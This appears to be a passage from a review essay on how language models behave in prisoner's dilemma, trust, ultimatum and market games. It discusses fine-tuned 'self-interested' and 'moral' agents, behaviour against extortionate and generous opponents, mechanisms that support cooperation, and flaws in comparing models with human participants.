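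One training example uses payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34. As first mover, the self-interested agent has an expected score of 47.2 points if it cooperates and 43.7 if it defects, so it cooperates because the other player may reciprocate. As second mover, it always defects. The moral agent also cooperates as first mover, but as second mover it returns cooperation. Returning cooperation lowers its expected score by about 1.5 points, but if both players used this strategy, each would average 81 points, compared with 62 if both used the self-interested strategy.

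This formula does not include the other player's points, so it does not describe a social value orientation. If the other player has defected in the example, a person at 45° should still cooperate, because they lose 4 points and the other player gains 52. The moral agent should defect, because two players with its strategy would never reach that position.

Each agent learned from 400 examples with different payoffs, each showing the calculation as well as the answer. After training, both agents clearly differed from the original model and from each other. Describing the same two preferences in a prompt had not produced these differences, because GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates with either description.

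The self-interested agent does not seem to have learned its formula, however. It cooperated on its first move in every session, with all six sets of payoffs. By my calculation from the beliefs used in training, a selfish player should do so with only one of the six. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the agent's stated beliefs. They suggest that too many of the training examples had cooperation as the right first move, which may have taught the agent to start by cooperating regardless of the payoffs.

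The moral agent responded more sensibly to the payoffs. It always returned cooperation in five of the six sets, but did so only 32 per cent of the time in the set with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. In that set, T + S is greater than 2R, so two players would earn more on average if the first mover cooperated and the second defected than if both cooperated.

### How far the training carried over

Lu and colleagues also gave both agents two games that were not in the training examples. In a trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to return some of the proceeds or keep everything. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get only 10 points if the other rejects it. The table shows how often the second player returned money in the trust game and accepted the most unequal offer in the ultimatum game, where accepting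 earned that player 15 points.

| Player | Returned money in the trust game | Accepted 15 points instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 55% | 0% |
| Trained to be moral | 88% | 2% |

A self-interested player should never return money and should always accept 15 points rather than 10. The agent trained for self-interest returned money more often than people did, and training made it less likely to accept the offer. The moral formula also favours accepting, since rejecting only loses points. Lu and colleagues describe the self-interested agent's average acceptance rate, 56 per cent over six offers, as high, but an agent that followed its formula would accept every time. These games are good evidence that the training changed behaviour beyond the game used for training, but did not instil the intended preference.

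The results from less similar tasks are also mixed. Lu and colleagues asked the agents whether an automated car should kill its one passenger to save ten pedestrians. Both agents and the untrained model always called this the moral choice, so their answers can't be used to judge the effect of training. When asked about buying such a car, the self-interested agent became less willing if family members would be passengers, while the moral agent did not.

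In a simulated market with two sellers, when prompts encouraged collusion, the untrained model set the highest prices and the moral agent the lowest, though all were above the competitive level. When prompts stressed competition, the moral agent charged less than a seller maximising its own profit would, which benefited customers even though the agent's formula did not include them.

### Playing against extortion and generosity

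Studies of models without such training report more varied behavior than GPT-4o's near-constant cooperation. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in 30-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model played 50 games against each of four fixed programs, two extortionate and two generous. The table shows how often the stronger program of each kind cooperates.

| Previous round | Extortionate program | Generous program |
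|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Only the model cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

Jung and colleagues measured how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. They also measured how much less each model cooperated after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected than after a round in which both cooperated. The next table gives both differences in percentage points.

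| Model | Trained to reason first | Generous minus extortionate | Fall after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Yes | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −12 | −28 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that ordinary models comply passively and are easy to exploit, while reasoning models give up cooperation for short-term gain. The two groups don't divide this clearly, since Olmo is a reasoning model but distinguished between partners even less than Gemma did. One group had only two models and the other three, so the differences could come from the particular models rather than from reasoning.

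The prompt told the models to maximise their total score, and against all four programs, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection. Over 30 rounds with the stronger extortionate program, a player who always cooperates can expect about 55 points, and the program about 113. If the player always defects, both get 30. Many people refuse to be exploited, giving up points to avoid falling behind. Llama's failure to retaliate is therefore unlike human behaviour, but it is consistent with the goal in the prompt.

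In its written reasoning, Qwen chose to defect because, if the partner cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 4*p* + 1 points in that round and cooperating earns only 3*p*. This mistakenly ignores how defecting affects the partner's later moves. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in one round might not give the highest total, the difference between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate programs rose from 53 to 80 points, but the reminder had little effect on Llama. Qwen could evidently take later rounds into account, but did not reliably do so without help.

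Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found GPT-4 unforgiving in ten-round games. After its partner defected once, it defected in every later round. By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, cite work by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello in which earlier models were more forgiving than people. An unforgiving model and a forgiving one can have the same cooperation rate with a partner who never defects.

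### What makes selfish models cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and three similar games. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

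The researchers then compared several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

- Under repetition, the same two models play again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- Under reputation, a model meets a new partner each round and sees that partner's past moves.
- A mediator can play for any model that hands over its decision, following a plan announced in advance.
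- A contract makes players pay each other according to their moves.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract makes cooperating the dominant choice if it requires anyone who defects on a cooperator to give them more than 1 point. With a transfer of 2 points, a player gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve a similar result by cooperating for both players when both hand over their decisions and defecting on behalf of a player who does so alone. Handing over the decision is then never worse than defecting.

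The next table combines all four games. It shows average earnings on a scale where 0 per cent is what players earn when everyone defects and 100 per cent is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The last column shows earnings after a simulation has made the higher-earning models more common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
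| Reputation, partner's own history | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, earlier partners' histories too | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation worked poorly, although Tewolde and colleagues proved that it can support full cooperation in theory if the histories are detailed enough. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. Contracts are easier for the models because, once one is in force, a model no longer has to predict how others will respond in later rounds.

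Selection reduced cooperation in single rounds but raised it under the other arrangements, because those arrangements let cooperators earn more than defectors. This is a strong argument for changing the game when the models' motives are uncertain. However, the researchers ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any particular pairing.

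The near-universal defection is poor evidence that the models are selfish, because the prompt instructed each one to maximise its own points. A model that defects may be following that instruction correctly. In Kelley and Thibaut's terms, the prompt told the models to treat the given matrix as the effective one.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which players contribute to a common fund, in situations where a moral norm conflicted with self-interest. Models often failed to act on the norm when doing so lowered their own payoff.

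### Are the human rates a fair comparison?

GPT-4o's cooperation rate varied between studies, from 97 per cent of first moves for Lu and colleagues to only about half the time for Tewolde and colleagues. The two teams used versions of the model from different months, different payoffs and different instructions, and the second player could see the first move in only one of the games. The early experiments found that people's cooperation rates also depend heavily on such details. Of these studies, Lu and colleagues made the fairest comparison between GPT-4o and people, because they gave the model the same payoffs as the human participants and adapted the participants' instructions.

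A model may recognise the game from its training data. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Jung and colleagues used the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and called the moves C and D, as textbooks do, which makes the game easy to recognise. Lu and colleagues' six sets of payoffs are a better control, but the payoffs keep the same order, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and a model may still recognise it.

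A stronger control would keep the wording and change the order of the payoffs, for example to T = 2, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. If a model told to maximise its points still defects, it must be relying on the wording or on a memory of the game.

The stakes are imaginary too. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a point was worth 50 cents, 50 dollars or 5,000 dollars, and its choices did not change. But the model received nothing in any version, so this result can't show how it would act if it had something to lose.

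Lu and colleagues compared 112 people with 50 GPT-4o sessions for each set of payoffs. Because the sessions all came from one model, they are more like 50 answers from one person than answers from 50 people. They show how consistent GPT-4o is, not how much the members of a population differ.

A language model's cooperation rate, like a person's, is not enough to identify its motive. With payoffs of 90, 75, 30 and 10 points, GPT-4o predicted that 69 per cent of players would return cooperation and 31 per cent would cooperate after a defection. A selfish player who believed this would expect 54.9 points from cooperating first and 48.6 from defecting. The model's cooperative first moves with these payoffs are therefore not evidence of concern for the other player.

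Its replies to cooperation are better evidence because the game ends there, and it gave up 15 points in this set by cooperating. But an aversion to being ahead, a habit of returning favours or training that favoured agreeable answers could also explain those replies. Researchers could separate these explanations as Messick and McClintock did, by using payoffs for which the explanations predict different moves. Lu and colleagues chose most of their training examples in a similar way, keeping only payoffs for which the intended preference gave a different answer from altruism, inequality aversion and the other alternatives. They could also use this method to choose payoffs for testing an untrained model.
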